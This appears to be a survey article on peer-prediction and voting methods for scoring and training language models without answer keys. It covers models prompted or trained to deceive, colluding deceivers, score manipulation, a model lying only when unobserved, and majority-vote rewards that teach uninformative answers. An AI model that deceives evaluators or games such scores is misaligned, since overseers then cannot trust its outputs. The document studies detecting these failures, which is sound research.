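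Comparing an agent's report with a noisy peer's also understates the information the agent has. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) gives an example that amounts to two reports of a fair coin flip, each wrong with the same probability. If that probability is 10 percent, each report contains 0.368 nats of information about the coin but only 0.222 nats about the other report.

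Robertson's alternative runs one model repeatedly. The questioner keeps the model's first answer, then asks the same question again until a new answer matches the first. The questioner also asks other randomly chosen questions until one of their answers matches it. A search that takes n attempts gets the value 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), or 0 if n is 1. The score is the value for the other questions minus the value for the same question. For example, if the same question produces a match on the first attempt and the other questions produce one on the fourth, the score is 1.83.

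On average, this payment equals the Shannon information that the model's answers contain about which question it received. Computing the payment requires no second model, but it can take any number of runs, and a critic must still decide what counts as a match when the answers are prose. A model receives the maximum average payment if it gives a different wrong answer to each question and repeats that answer on every run.

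### The scores compared on the same tests

In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested these scores against four language-model judges on seven data sets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. In 37 tests, they removed or corrupted information and checked whether the average score fell significantly. In 30 others, they rephrased, padded or slanted the text and checked whether the score rose.

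| Score | Lost information it failed to penalize (of 37) | Manipulations that raised it (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 15 | 0 |
| TVD-MI, claim by claim | 3 | 0 |
| Four judges | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |

TVD-MI passed all 30 manipulation tests, but a score that never changed would pass them too. On two of the three peer-review data sets, TVD-MI didn't fall significantly even when a rewrite reversed the reviewer's verdict, because a review that recommends rejection is as easy to match to its paper as one that recommends acceptance.

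The claim-by-claim version is new in this comparison. It splits the reference into separate claims, and the critic checks whether the candidate's text supports each one. The score is the share of claims the text supports, minus the share it supports in references about other papers or questions. This version detected the reversed verdicts, and nothing in the tests inflated its score. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as the critic, none of the 30 manipulations worked, but 20 worked when the same model was used as a judge. This is good evidence that the question put to the model matters, as Robertson and Koyejo argued.

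GEM failed mostly on reviews from ICLR 2026, where rephrasing raised its score by 0.07 standard deviations. Rephrasing had not raised the score in the earlier GEM experiments, but the new prompt also let the model reorganize the review. Rephrasing raised the score from a Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge by 0.25.

Judges still agreed best with human graders. The strongest judge, GPT-5-mini, had rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.63 with human grades on two sets of student reviews, compared with 0.46 and 0.48 for GEM and 0.20 and 0.47 for the claim-by-claim score. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may also have been correct grades. They gave medical answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written from the question alone much higher marks than the originals. Xu and colleagues count Haiku's answers as degraded, but those answers may have been better.

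All the manipulations were fixed edits chosen in advance. Training a model to maximize one of these scores would test many more and reinforce those that raised the score. Xu and colleagues prove that if the average score is never more than ε away from the true mutual information, a manipulation can raise it by at most 2ε. This bound protects a training run only if ε is small for every kind of text the model might produce, including kinds absent from the critic's training data.

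## Using a weak model to judge and train stronger ones

Qiu and colleagues score and train language models with the help of much smaller ones, some with only 135 million parameters. The small model is called the expert, although it may know far less than the models it helps to score. It estimates how probable one model's answer is, with and without seeing another's, instead of rating the answers directly. The second model is scored on how much its answer helped the expert predict the first model's answer.

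In a talk, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because going round the larger circle adds a turn, though the obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii. The same problem appeared in the 1982 SAT, and the person who set it got it wrong. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can guess that others will say 3, but someone who believes it is 3 has little reason to expect anyone to say 4. A questioner who can't do the mathematics could therefore trust the person who can predict the others' answers but whose own answer the others can't predict.

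Asking respondents for both answers and predictions only works if they are honest. If the questioner rewards them for predicting well and for being hard to predict, they can predict honestly but answer the puzzle at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore collect only the respondents' answers and have the expert make the predictions.

### The score

Each round has three roles. The source is the agent that receives the score, the target is a peer whose answer the expert has to predict, and the expert is the model that predicts it. Write A(s) and A(t) for the two answers. The source's score is the sum, over all targets t and experts j, of

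log Prⱼ( A(t) | A(s) ) − log Prⱼ( A(t) )

This is the same gain in log probability that GEM uses for reviews. Targets earn nothing, but each agent serves as both source and target and can't tell which role its answer is filling. Experts can also earn a reward equal to the sum of the two log probabilities, and this logarithmic rule gives them a reason to state both honestly. Qiu and colleagues didn't use these expert rewards in their experiments, where the experts were fixed models. The design extends a three-agent mechanism that Schoenebeck and Yu published in 2023.

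In the claim-checking example, suppose the expert knows the prior. A model that saw "no" has an expected score of +0.040 if it says "no" and −0.047 if it says "yes". A model that saw "yes" has an expected score of +0.008 if it says "yes" and −0.071 if it says "no". The gaps between honest and dishonest reports are the same as under the logarithmic scores of Miller and colleagues, because the mechanism subtracts a term that the source can't affect.

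Unlike the puzzle, however, the score is symmetric. By Bayes' rule, seeing A raises an ideal expert's log probability of B by exactly as much as seeing B raises its log probability of A, so two agents scored only against each other would always tie, even if one knew much more. A better-informed agent can score higher only when there are other peers to compare it with, or when the expert's predictions are imperfect.

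For written answers, the procedure is as follows:

1. The expert reads three earlier questions with the answers of both agents, presented as two students called Alice and Bob.
2. It reads a new question and Alice's answer, along with a request to fill in Bob's.
3. The mechanism feeds it Bob's actual answer and records the log probability.
4. The mechanism repeats this without any of Alice's answers and subtracts the result.

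The agents write out their reasoning in up to 512 tokens, so the score depends mostly on the reasoning and only a little on the final answer. Unlike the mechanisms for written reviews, this procedure doesn't rewrite the answers to remove each agent's style.

### Two theorems and the pool they require

The first theorem assumes that all agents and experts share a prior, which the mechanism doesn't need to know. It shows that if everyone is honest, no agent can expect to gain by deviating alone, and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. The proof reuses the earlier arguments from the logarithmic rule for the first claim and the data processing inequality for the second, so it also doesn't cover agents that coordinate on a shared cue.

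(The basic algorithm, as printed, also pairs each answer with itself, which would reward an answer merely for being hard to predict. The proofs leave these pairs out.)

The second theorem drops the shared prior. Each agent and each expert draws its prior independently from one population of priors, and the mechanism averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. Two constants limit how much beliefs can vary. I₀ is the most that one agent's answer can change the log probability of another's, and L₀ is the largest difference between the log probabilities that two priors give to the same answer. With n agents and m experts, the theorem requires

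m, n ≥ 16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log( (I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ )

where |A| is the number of possible answers. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no agent can expect to gain more than ε by abandoning honesty alone. The intuition is that a lie tailored to one peer's or one expert's peculiar beliefs does badly against a large and varied group.

The formula gives very large group sizes. With I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a question with four options needs about 1,500 agents and 1,500 experts to meet the condition. If the answers are strings of up to 1,023 characters, close to an example in the paper, it needs about 1.6 million of each. The proof also contains a version of this condition with ε² in place of ε, which would make the numbers larger. These sizes are sufficient but may not be necessary. The experiments used at most 16 agents and six experts.

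The theorem also assumes that the experts' beliefs come from the same population as the agents', whereas the experiments deliberately use experts that are far less capable. Qiu and colleagues argue that a large capability gap fits the theory well, because the stronger model's extra knowledge is like a private signal that the weaker model lacks. That is a fair reading of how the theory treats agents, but both theorems still require the experts to supply probabilities that a 135-million-parameter model has no obvious way of getting right. The case for weak experts therefore has to come from the experiments.

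### Repairing a model trained to deceive

In the training experiment, the agents were four copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one of them told to answer deceptively. The only expert was SmolLM, with 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, from mathematics and medicine to law and general knowledge, and rewrote them all to take free-form answers. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy.

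They first damaged a Llama model by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then they tried to repair it with direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each of the 120,000 pairs consisted of a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to one question. The original model's accuracy was 50.80 percent. The recovery figures below appear to belong to the run with the 135-million-parameter expert:

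| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after 6,400 steps of repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.10% | 47.70% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.45% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.24% | 43.23% | 54% |

Qiu and colleagues say this recovered most of the lost accuracy, which slightly overstates the result, since one of the three runs recovered just under half. For comparison, they also built the pairs from a language-model judge's scores. Peer prediction with the tiny expert restored more accuracy than a judge of the same size, and more than Mistral 7B, a judge about 50 times larger. They plot the judges' results without giving figures, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

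The result shows that a very weak model can pick out better answers often enough to be useful in training. It is less clear how much the repaired model learned from the scores and how much from the answers themselves. The agents that produced the pairs seem to have been undamaged copies of Llama, three of them honest. In that case, the preferred answers were mostly samples from the model that the repair was meant to restore.

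Qiu and colleagues also take the result as a sign that the score withstands optimization pressure. The pressure was mild, because the pairs were fixed in advance. The model never tried out new answers during training, so it couldn't learn to produce ones that the expert would wrongly score highly. When they applied the same training to ordinary Llama, accuracy hardly changed. In a separate test with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction training did raise models' peer prediction scores, so a higher score doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

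There appears to be no published replication yet. The closest later work, *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had three small models from different families answer mathematics problems in turn. Each model saw the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the reference. Each earlier answer's score, r, was how much it raised the log probability of the last answer. All the models then trained on their own answers, with full weight for the last model's answer and a weight of 1/(1 + e^(r/3)) for each earlier one. After five rounds without an answer key, average accuracy had risen by 3.0, 2.2 and 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems.

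These gains are only indirect evidence for peer prediction. The weight falls as the score rises, from 0.5 at r = 0 to 0.12 at r = 6. Feng and colleagues intend this to correct the models that were furthest from the group's answer. But the training makes each model more likely to repeat what it wrote, so the formula reinforces the least informative answers most, whereas a peer prediction reward would reinforce them least. The improvement may come more from practice at answering after reading other models' attempts. The models also trained on the problems they were later tested on, though without seeing the solutions.

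### Ranking honest models

Qiu and colleagues also used the score to evaluate models without training them. With Mistral 7B as the expert, they compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Average scores tended to rise with model size, which is the right order because larger models in one family usually reason better.

The score worked much better in some subjects than in others. The table gives the correlation between average score and accuracy.

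| Subjects | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and technical subjects | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The two broad groups contain 123 and 132 data points, three for each of the 85 subjects, so each point seems to be one model's result in one subject. The narrower categories must contain far fewer points, and the −0.56 in particular could be unreliable. Still, the pattern has a plausible explanation. A worked solution gives the expert numbers and intermediate steps that are likely to appear in another solution, while a one-line fact gives it much less, and a model that knows the fact may have nothing to add. Many of the questions that nobody can check by calculation, where a questioner most needs the score, are in the subjects where it does worst.

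Scoring takes a manageable amount of compute. Evaluating two 8-billion-parameter models on about 37,000 questions with a 7-billion-parameter expert takes 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, while a judge of the same size takes 10 to 30 hours to grade a single model.

### Catching deceivers with smaller and smaller experts

To test resistance to deception, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to be informative and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. They used a further prompt to remove any admission that an answer was false. The copies came from Gemma 2 (2 or 27 billion parameters) or Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. They then measured how well a simple statistical model could tell from the scores which answers were honest. They report its cross-entropy loss, which is 0.693 for random guessing and lower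 for better predictions.

Smaller experts were better at detecting deception, which Qiu and colleagues call inverse scaling. The loss fell as the gap in size between agents and expert grew, and the method still worked when the agents were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Judges got worse as the gap grew, and did worse than random guessing against much larger deceivers. A 135-million-parameter expert detected deception better than a 7-billion-parameter judge.

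The smallest judges were a weak baseline. They had to answer with a whole number from 1 to 10 after reading a few scored examples. In one set of results, a judge with 360 million parameters gave both honest and deceptive answers an average score above 9 in every subject. A model that gives almost everything top marks is unable to do the task rather than deceived, and it might have done better if asked to choose between two answers. This problem doesn't invalidate the comparison with the 7-billion-parameter judge, but all the models date from 2024, and a current judge of that size could do better.

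Scores predicted honesty better with more agents, in tests with up to 16 copies of Llama. Combining several experts tended to beat using the best single one, as long as the smaller experts counted for more. Weighting each expert in inverse proportion to its size worked best. The improvement was small, at a few hundredths of the variance in honesty that the scores explained.

### The juror and the informant

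Qiu and colleagues explain inverse scaling by comparing the expert to a juror who must predict a defendant's answer with the help of an informant. The defendant is the target and the informant is the source. A juror as capable as the other two can work out most of the answer alone, so the informant's testimony changes the prediction little. A much weaker juror has to rely on the testimony, so the prediction improves greatly when it is honest and suffers greatly when it is false. This widens the gap between the scores for honest and false testimony.

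This explanation fits the good results in mathematics and physics, where a small expert can rarely solve the problem itself. GRE-bench provides some independent support, since it ranked DeepSeek-R1 above GPT-3.5 Turbo only when using the smaller of its two predictors.

One result in the paper's appendix is harder to explain. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the score had a correlation of −0.16 with whether an answer was correct, compared with 0.24 for the marks of a 7-billion-parameter judge. The negative correlation means that correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. If a capable juror simply ignored the testimony, the correlation would be close to zero, so a weakening signal doesn't fully explain the result. A developer who chose the stronger expert as a precaution would have been better off using a judge.

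Alternatively, a very small expert may work as a crude measure of text overlap. It can't follow the argument, so it predicts that Bob will reuse Alice's terms, numbers and phrases. Honest copies of one model overlap heavily, and a deceptive copy stands out. The small expert would then do well for a reason that has little to do with truth, and it would fail against a deceptive agent that keeps the usual wording and changes one step. The size of the gap can't show which explanation is right, because for any given set of agents the gap widened only when the expert shrank. Comparing the expert with an ordinary measure of text similarity would be more informative.

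Models instructed to lie may also lie in unusually obvious ways. Qiu and colleagues therefore ran a test with MisleadLM, a model that other researchers had trained on human feedback in the ordinary way and that had learned to mislead people in the process. The other agents came from several model families. Weaker experts were again better at identifying the deceptive model. This is the most realistic test in the paper, but MisleadLM differs from the other agents in more than its honesty, and those differences could partly explain a low score. The researchers could rule this out for the models instructed to lie by comparing honest and deceptive versions of the same model.

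### When most of the agents deceive

Scoring agents against their peers is most obviously at risk when the peers are dishonest. Qiu and colleagues tested this with four copies of Llama, varying the number of deceivers from one to three. With Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest agents, but two or three deceivers scored higher than the honest agents. A questioner who trusted those higher scores would have mistaken the deceivers for the honest agents.

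With an expert of 360 million parameters, honesty still mostly scored higher than deception. The researchers also compared each agent's score with the score it would have received if it alone had switched to deception, which is the comparison that matters for an equilibrium. Across all subjects combined, honesty scored higher whether one, two or three of the agents were deceivers. This counts against the idea that a small expert measures only overlap between answers, since an honest agent among three deceivers has no honest peer to resemble. A convincing lie may borrow enough from the correct solution that an honest answer helps predict it.

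However, the deceivers in these tests all had the same instruction to lie but hadn't agreed on which lie to tell. Four copies of one model may give the same wrong answer fairly often, but agents that had agreed on one in advance would match every time. The theorems cover only an agent that deviates alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

The choice of expert can therefore reverse the verdict. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that performs best. This is sensible as long as the agents behave the same way on questions the questioner can't check. A model that lies only when it predicts it won't be caught would answer honestly during the trial, so the trial wouldn't show how the chosen expert handles its lies.

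In their talk, Qiu and colleagues raise a further problem that affects honest agents too. If an agent knows something and knows that no other agent does, mentioning it can't help anyone predict the others, so the agent gets no reward for it. To address both this and collusion, they propose a large and diverse group, where an agent can't be sure that it alone knows something and collusion is harder to organize. They suggest adding human respondents to the models for the same reason. In the slides, they describe these remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions". A group of people and weaker models can help score what they partly know themselves, but the strongest model would still get no reward for a discovery that it alone has made.

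## Combining the votes of several language models

A developer with several models and no answer key may only want to combine their answers into the best single answer, without retraining any of the models. The usual method is a majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no other rule is more accurate if the models are equally accurate, err independently and receive the answer options in random order.

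In practice, models differ in accuracy and their errors are correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option. Several researchers have scored models against their peers to try to recover some of the correct answers that a majority vote misses.

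### Peer Elicitation Games

The most ambitious attempt is *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. One model, the generator, answers questions, and three models, the discriminators, judge its answers. One of the three is the same model as the generator, and all have about 7 billion parameters. The method works on batches of eight questions:

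1. The generator proposes an answer to each question.
2. Each discriminator gives a probability that the answer is correct, and reports "correct" or "incorrect" with that probability.
3. The mechanism splits the batch in two and pays each discriminator by Kong's determinant rule, summed over its peers.
4. An algorithm called online mirror descent adjusts the discriminators' probabilities. It multiplies each probability by e^(0.1 × slope), where the slope is how fast the payment rises with that probability, and rescales the results to add up to 1.
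5. After ten rounds of adjustment, the discriminators vote. The generator earns a reward for matching the majority.

The models' weights never change. The table compares the final vote with the best of four baselines, which also used a majority vote, and with the best single discriminator before the game.

| Accuracy (%) | Best baseline | Best single discriminator | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|---|
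| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

The gains over the best baseline are large, at 10.7 points on MMLU and 9.0 on ARC-Challenge. But on three of the four datasets, including these two, the best discriminator alone beat every baseline. A developer who knew which model to trust would therefore have gained only 8.0 points on MMLU and 4.1 on ARC-Challenge by combining the votes. The paper also compares the 87 percent on ARC-Challenge with 56 percent for LLaMA-65B, a much larger model from 2023. Most of that difference comes from using a newer model, since one of the discriminators scored 82.9 percent by itself.

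The 22.5 percent accuracy on GPQA isn't evidence of knowledge, because guessing among four options gives 25 percent on average, and with 448 questions the difference could be due to chance. The baselines did significantly worse than guessing, so replacing their answers with random ones would also have raised accuracy.

### What the payments reward

The paper attributes the gains partly to the incentive for truthful reporting. The mathematics of the update suggests another explanation. Take one half of a batch, with n questions. Let pₖ be the probability of "correct" that one discriminator gives on question k, and qₖ the probability that a peer gives. If they draw their reports independently from these probabilities, the expected determinant is

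n × Σₖ (pₖ − p̄)(qₖ − q̄)

where p̄ and q̄ are the averages over the n questions. To derive this, take any two questions, k and l. Their contribution to the expected determinant is (pₖ − pₗ)(qₖ − qₗ), and adding up all the pairs gives the formula.

The payment is the product of two such determinants. As long as the other half's determinant is positive, a discriminator earns more by raising its probability on answers that its peer rates above average and lowering it on the rest. Suppose a peer gives four answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.65. The discriminator then earns more by accepting the first answer, even if its own estimate for that answer is low, and by rejecting the third, even though the peer gives it a 0.6 probability of being correct.

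When the algorithm adjusts each question separately, these payments therefore reward moving towards one's peers. The theorem behind the determinant rule doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each agent knows only its own signal and uses the same strategy on every question. Here, the slope of the payment on each question contains information about the peers' reports on that question, and the discriminator's probability changes in response, so the discriminators are in effect communicating.

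The results fit this explanation. On MMLU, the three discriminators began with accuracies of 62.7, 46.2 and 42.4 percent and ended less than a percentage point apart, averaging 68.6 percent. All three finished above the best starting score, so they did more than copy the strongest model. Pooling three partly independent opinions can produce this improvement without any incentive to be honest. The adjustments took under 20 seconds for each dataset on an older graphics card, so the models evidently didn't reread the questions.

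Three tests that the paper does not include could help separate the two explanations. The simplest would remove the payments and updates, subtract each discriminator's average probability, average the results across discriminators and choose the highest-rated answer. If this also reached about 70 percent on MMLU, the determinant payments would add little. A second test would keep the update but pay for plain agreement. A third, stricter test would let the discriminators learn a general reporting strategy on some questions and apply it to new ones without seeing their peers' reports. An incentive for honesty should still help there, but copying peers could not.

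### Convergence to the truth or to "correct"

The paper's theoretical conclusions also go further than its assumptions support. The researchers treat the discriminators' errors as independent because the models run separately, but two of the three are Qwen models or built on one, and the third comes from the same developer as one of those two. One model is both generator and discriminator, so it judges its own answers. The theory also requires the questions to be alike. Accuracy tended to slip on three of the four datasets when the researchers enlarged the batches from 4 to as many as 15 questions, which they attribute to greater variety within a batch.

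According to the last theorem, the discriminators converge to the game's unique equilibrium, which is truthful. But under the determinant rule, always saying "correct" is also an equilibrium, and so is swapping "correct" and "incorrect". The paper confines the updates to a small neighbourhood of a truthful policy, and the truthful equilibrium can be unique at most within that neighbourhood.

Even there, the proof needs the payment to be concave, so that each further step towards honesty adds less than the one before. With the determinant payment, each step adds more. A discriminator halfway between always saying "correct" and honesty earns a quarter of the honest payment, so the second half of the way adds three times as much as the first. The payment pushes a discriminator towards honesty if its reports are positively correlated with its signal, and towards reporting the opposite of its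 signal if they are negatively correlated. If its reports ignore the signal, there is no push in either direction. The paper suggests starting from a model fine-tuned to be truthful, but such a model has little need for the incentive, and the experiments used ordinary models.

In one example in the paper, the discriminators' majority verdict after the game was "correct" for all eight generated answers, the same result as always saying "correct". This verdict was right for six answers, up from five before the game, but the discriminators now unanimously accepted a wrong answer about Jupiter's moon Europa that they had previously rejected by two votes to one. One batch can't show how often this happens, and the benchmark scores require choosing among several options, which a discriminator that rates every option equally couldn't do.

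### Looking for surprisingly popular answers

Prelec's approach to a misleading majority is to compare the votes with what voters expected. *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) applied this idea to groups of classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, adapted it to a single language model. Goel's score for an answer r to a question q is

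P(r | q) / P(r | "?")

The denominator is the answer's probability after a bare question mark. Like the Peer Truth Serum's payment, the score favours answers that are more common in this context than usual. An LLM may answer that Adam and Eve ate an apple because the claim is common in its training text. The ratio reduces the advantage an answer gets from being common everywhere.

Goel tested the score on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the most probable answer was true 34 percent of the time, and the answer with the highest ratio was true 58 percent of the time. Most of this gain came from removing a bias against long answers, since simply adjusting the ordinary probability for length raised accuracy to 54 percent. For GPT-2 XL, an older model, the length adjustment made no difference, and the ratio raised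 accuracy from 36 to 52 percent.

The ratio did badly when the right answer was generic. On questions about misinformation, Llama's accuracy fell from 75 to 8 percent. The benchmark's right answer to many of these questions is "I have no comment", which is plausible after almost any question and so gets a low ratio. Goel's method also did not use a panel of voters, so it provides little evidence about combining models.

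Liu (2026), in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, tested the serum on a panel of four language models that judged 871 code-review items. Every variant of the serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. A smaller test on 150 questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge showed the same pattern.

The difference on the code reviews was statistically significant, but it apparently rests on few items. The p-values of 0.031, 0.0078 and 0.0039 match an exact test in which the serum and the majority differed in accuracy on only six, eight and nine items respectively, with the majority right every time.

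Yet the serum improved calibration. A well-calibrated method is right 90 percent of the time when it is 90 percent confident. Every variant reduced the average calibration error by 21 to 32 percent relative to majority vote. Liu attributes both results to shrinkage, in which the serum pulls extreme scores towards the middle. This loses some correct answers but reduces overconfidence, which makes the serum more useful for deciding which answers to double-check than for choosing the answers.

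Liu gives three reasons why the serum doesn't improve accuracy. The models share much of their training data, so their errors aren't independent. They aren't strategic agents, so the incentive doesn't change their answers. And the confidence they state is sampled text, which may not reflect any consistent set of beliefs.

### Why correcting the majority can backfire

Ai and colleagues show that the surprisingly popular rule can do worse than majority voting even when errors are independent. They calculate the models' predictions from how often their answers coincide across many questions, instead of asking the models for them. In their example, two of four models are always right and the other two toss coins. When both coin tossers are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. The two reliable models always agree, so each one's vote predicts the other's, and the expected number of votes for the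 correct answer is 2.33. The correct answer gets only 2, so the rule picks the wrong one. In this example, majority voting with random tie-breaking is right 7/8 of the time, while the surprisingly popular rule is right 3/4 of the time.

The surprisingly popular rule was designed to correct a crowd's shared bias towards one answer. Shuffling the options removes any prior preference for a label, which leaves no such bias to correct, so the rule instead discounts the agreement of the best models. Ai and colleagues reverse the correction by using the predictions each model would have implied had it answered differently. Their inverse rule is always right in the example. They prove that the correct answer's average lead is largest under the inverse rule, smaller under majority voting, and smallest under the surprisingly popular rule. A larger average lead doesn't guarantee higher accuracy in every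 case, but the three rules ranked in the same order in their simulations.

They also weight votes by accuracy. With two options, the best weight for a model that is right with probability x is ln(x/(1 − x)), which is 2.20 for a model that is right 90 percent of the time and 0.41 for one right 60 percent. Like the surrogate scores for forecasters, this method can estimate accuracies from patterns of agreement across questions, without an answer key. The next table shows the results for four models from 2024, including GPT-4o.

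| Accuracy (%) | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Predicting who will leave a maternal health programme | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

The improvements over majority voting are small but consistent. On MMLU, however, the best single model beat every combination. As with the surrogate scores, mistakes that the models share can distort the estimates, which account only for differences in question difficulty.

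The same approach can screen sources as well as models. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* describes a system that splits a draft summary into claims and finds each source's position on every claim. The system then scores the sources by peer prediction across the claims and removes unreliable ones before rewriting the summary.

### More votes, same mistakes

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sampling more answers helps when nobody can check them. The researchers drew 25 answers to each question from open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, and also pooled answers across models. They tried majority voting, the surprisingly popular rule, choosing the most confident answer, and weighting votes by confidence or by predicted popularity.

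No voting rule consistently beat a single answer. On 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended, every rule did about as well as guessing. The models predicted one another's votes much better than they predicted the truth. Predicting votes well isn't enough for the surprisingly popular rule, which needs some voters who know the right answer and expect to be outvoted.

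On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 percent of the time. Yet an appendix reports that the surprisingly popular rule produced large gains there. Both could be true if majority voting did even worse, but a rule that is wrong on four questions out of five would still be unusable. The reversed rule did no better than chance on the other datasets, so a questioner without an answer key couldn't know when to reverse it.

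With 100 questions or fewer per dataset, the individual comparisons often have margins of error of 8 to 10 points, so the experiment couldn't detect a difference as small as Liu's. One set of results also looks suspicious. On common-sense questions, a 20-billion-parameter model averaged 62.5 percent for single answers but only 38.9 percent for majority votes. For both figures to be right, the model must have answered correctly at least 39 percent of the time on the questions where its majority answer was wrong. With votes that close, the leading answer should often change between two sets of samples, yet it changed in only 1.5 percent of cases across the models tested on this dataset. An error in processing the answers may explain the low majority-vote score better than a failure of voting.

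Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that no rule based only on agreement, confidence or predicted popularity can reliably make correlated models more truthful. This is clearly right when all the models give the same wrong answer with the same confidence and predictions, because a unanimous correct answer would look the same. Their conclusion doesn't rule out the modest gains from Ai and colleagues' weights, which use answers to other questions to estimate which models are more reliable.

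### Training a model to agree with itself

Some developers also use the majority answer as a training reward. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on questions without an answer key. It samples 64 answers to each question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the answers that match it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the same reward, on the grounds that a majority answer is usually better than a single one and so gives the model something to learn from.

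This is output agreement, with samples from one model as the peers, and it has the same weaknesses. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. More samples don't fix this. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.6, the majority of 5 samples is right 68 percent of the time, and the majority of 65 samples about 95 percent. If the probability is 0.4, these figures fall to 32 and 5 percent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that extra samples only make the majority more stable, and that without outside supervision a stable wrong majority generally looks just like a right one.

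A model can also learn to give final answers that ignore the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained in this way on science problems. After 846 training steps, it calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a problem about a spinning wheel and again answered 0. All its samples agreed, so it received the full reward, and training had therefore led it to an uninformative equilibrium.

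Dasgupta and Ghosh's penalty for matching across different questions would remove the reward for always answering 0, but not the reward for popular mistakes that differ from question to question.

Training on majority answers can still improve a model that is usually right, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that it can have much the same effect as training on verified answers. Researchers still disagree about when this holds. The danger is greatest when the model stops producing the correct answer, because training can then no longer reinforce it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes safeguards that, for one of three models, raised average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems from 57.6 to 59.7 percent. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses external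 tools to check answers before they count toward the majority, so that a popular wrong answer can lose its reward. This works only where a tool can check the answer, and in those cases the questioner has less need to compare answers from peers.

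## The Bayesian truth serum as a training reward against sycophancy

A developer can also score a model's samples with the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than predicted rather than the most common answer. Mytsyk and colleagues use it as a training reward against sycophancy. The goal is for the model to give the same answer whether or not the user expresses a false belief.

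### One training step

Their main data set has 1,000 true/false questions, each with a user's remark that favours the wrong answer. For example, one question asks whether Sucre is the capital of Bolivia, and the user claims to have heard that it is La Paz. The researchers trained on 800 questions, used 100 to decide which version of the model to keep, and used the last 100 as the test. Each training step has four parts:

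1. The model receives the remark, the question and a randomly assigned role and goal, such as a climate scientist who should be engaging.
2. It writes 64 separate responses, each with some reasoning, an answer and a prediction of the percentage of "true" answers.
3. The serum scores each response against the answers and predictions of all 64, with equal weight on the information score and the prediction score (α = 1).
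4. An algorithm called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

The score does not use the correct answer. Suppose 24 of the 64 responses say "true", 40 say "false", and all 64 predict that 30 percent will say "true". "True" is more common than predicted, so each "true" response scores +0.21 and each "false" response scores −0.13. After step 4 these scores become +1.29 and −0.77, so training pushes the model towards "true", whereas a majority-vote reward would have pushed it towards "false".

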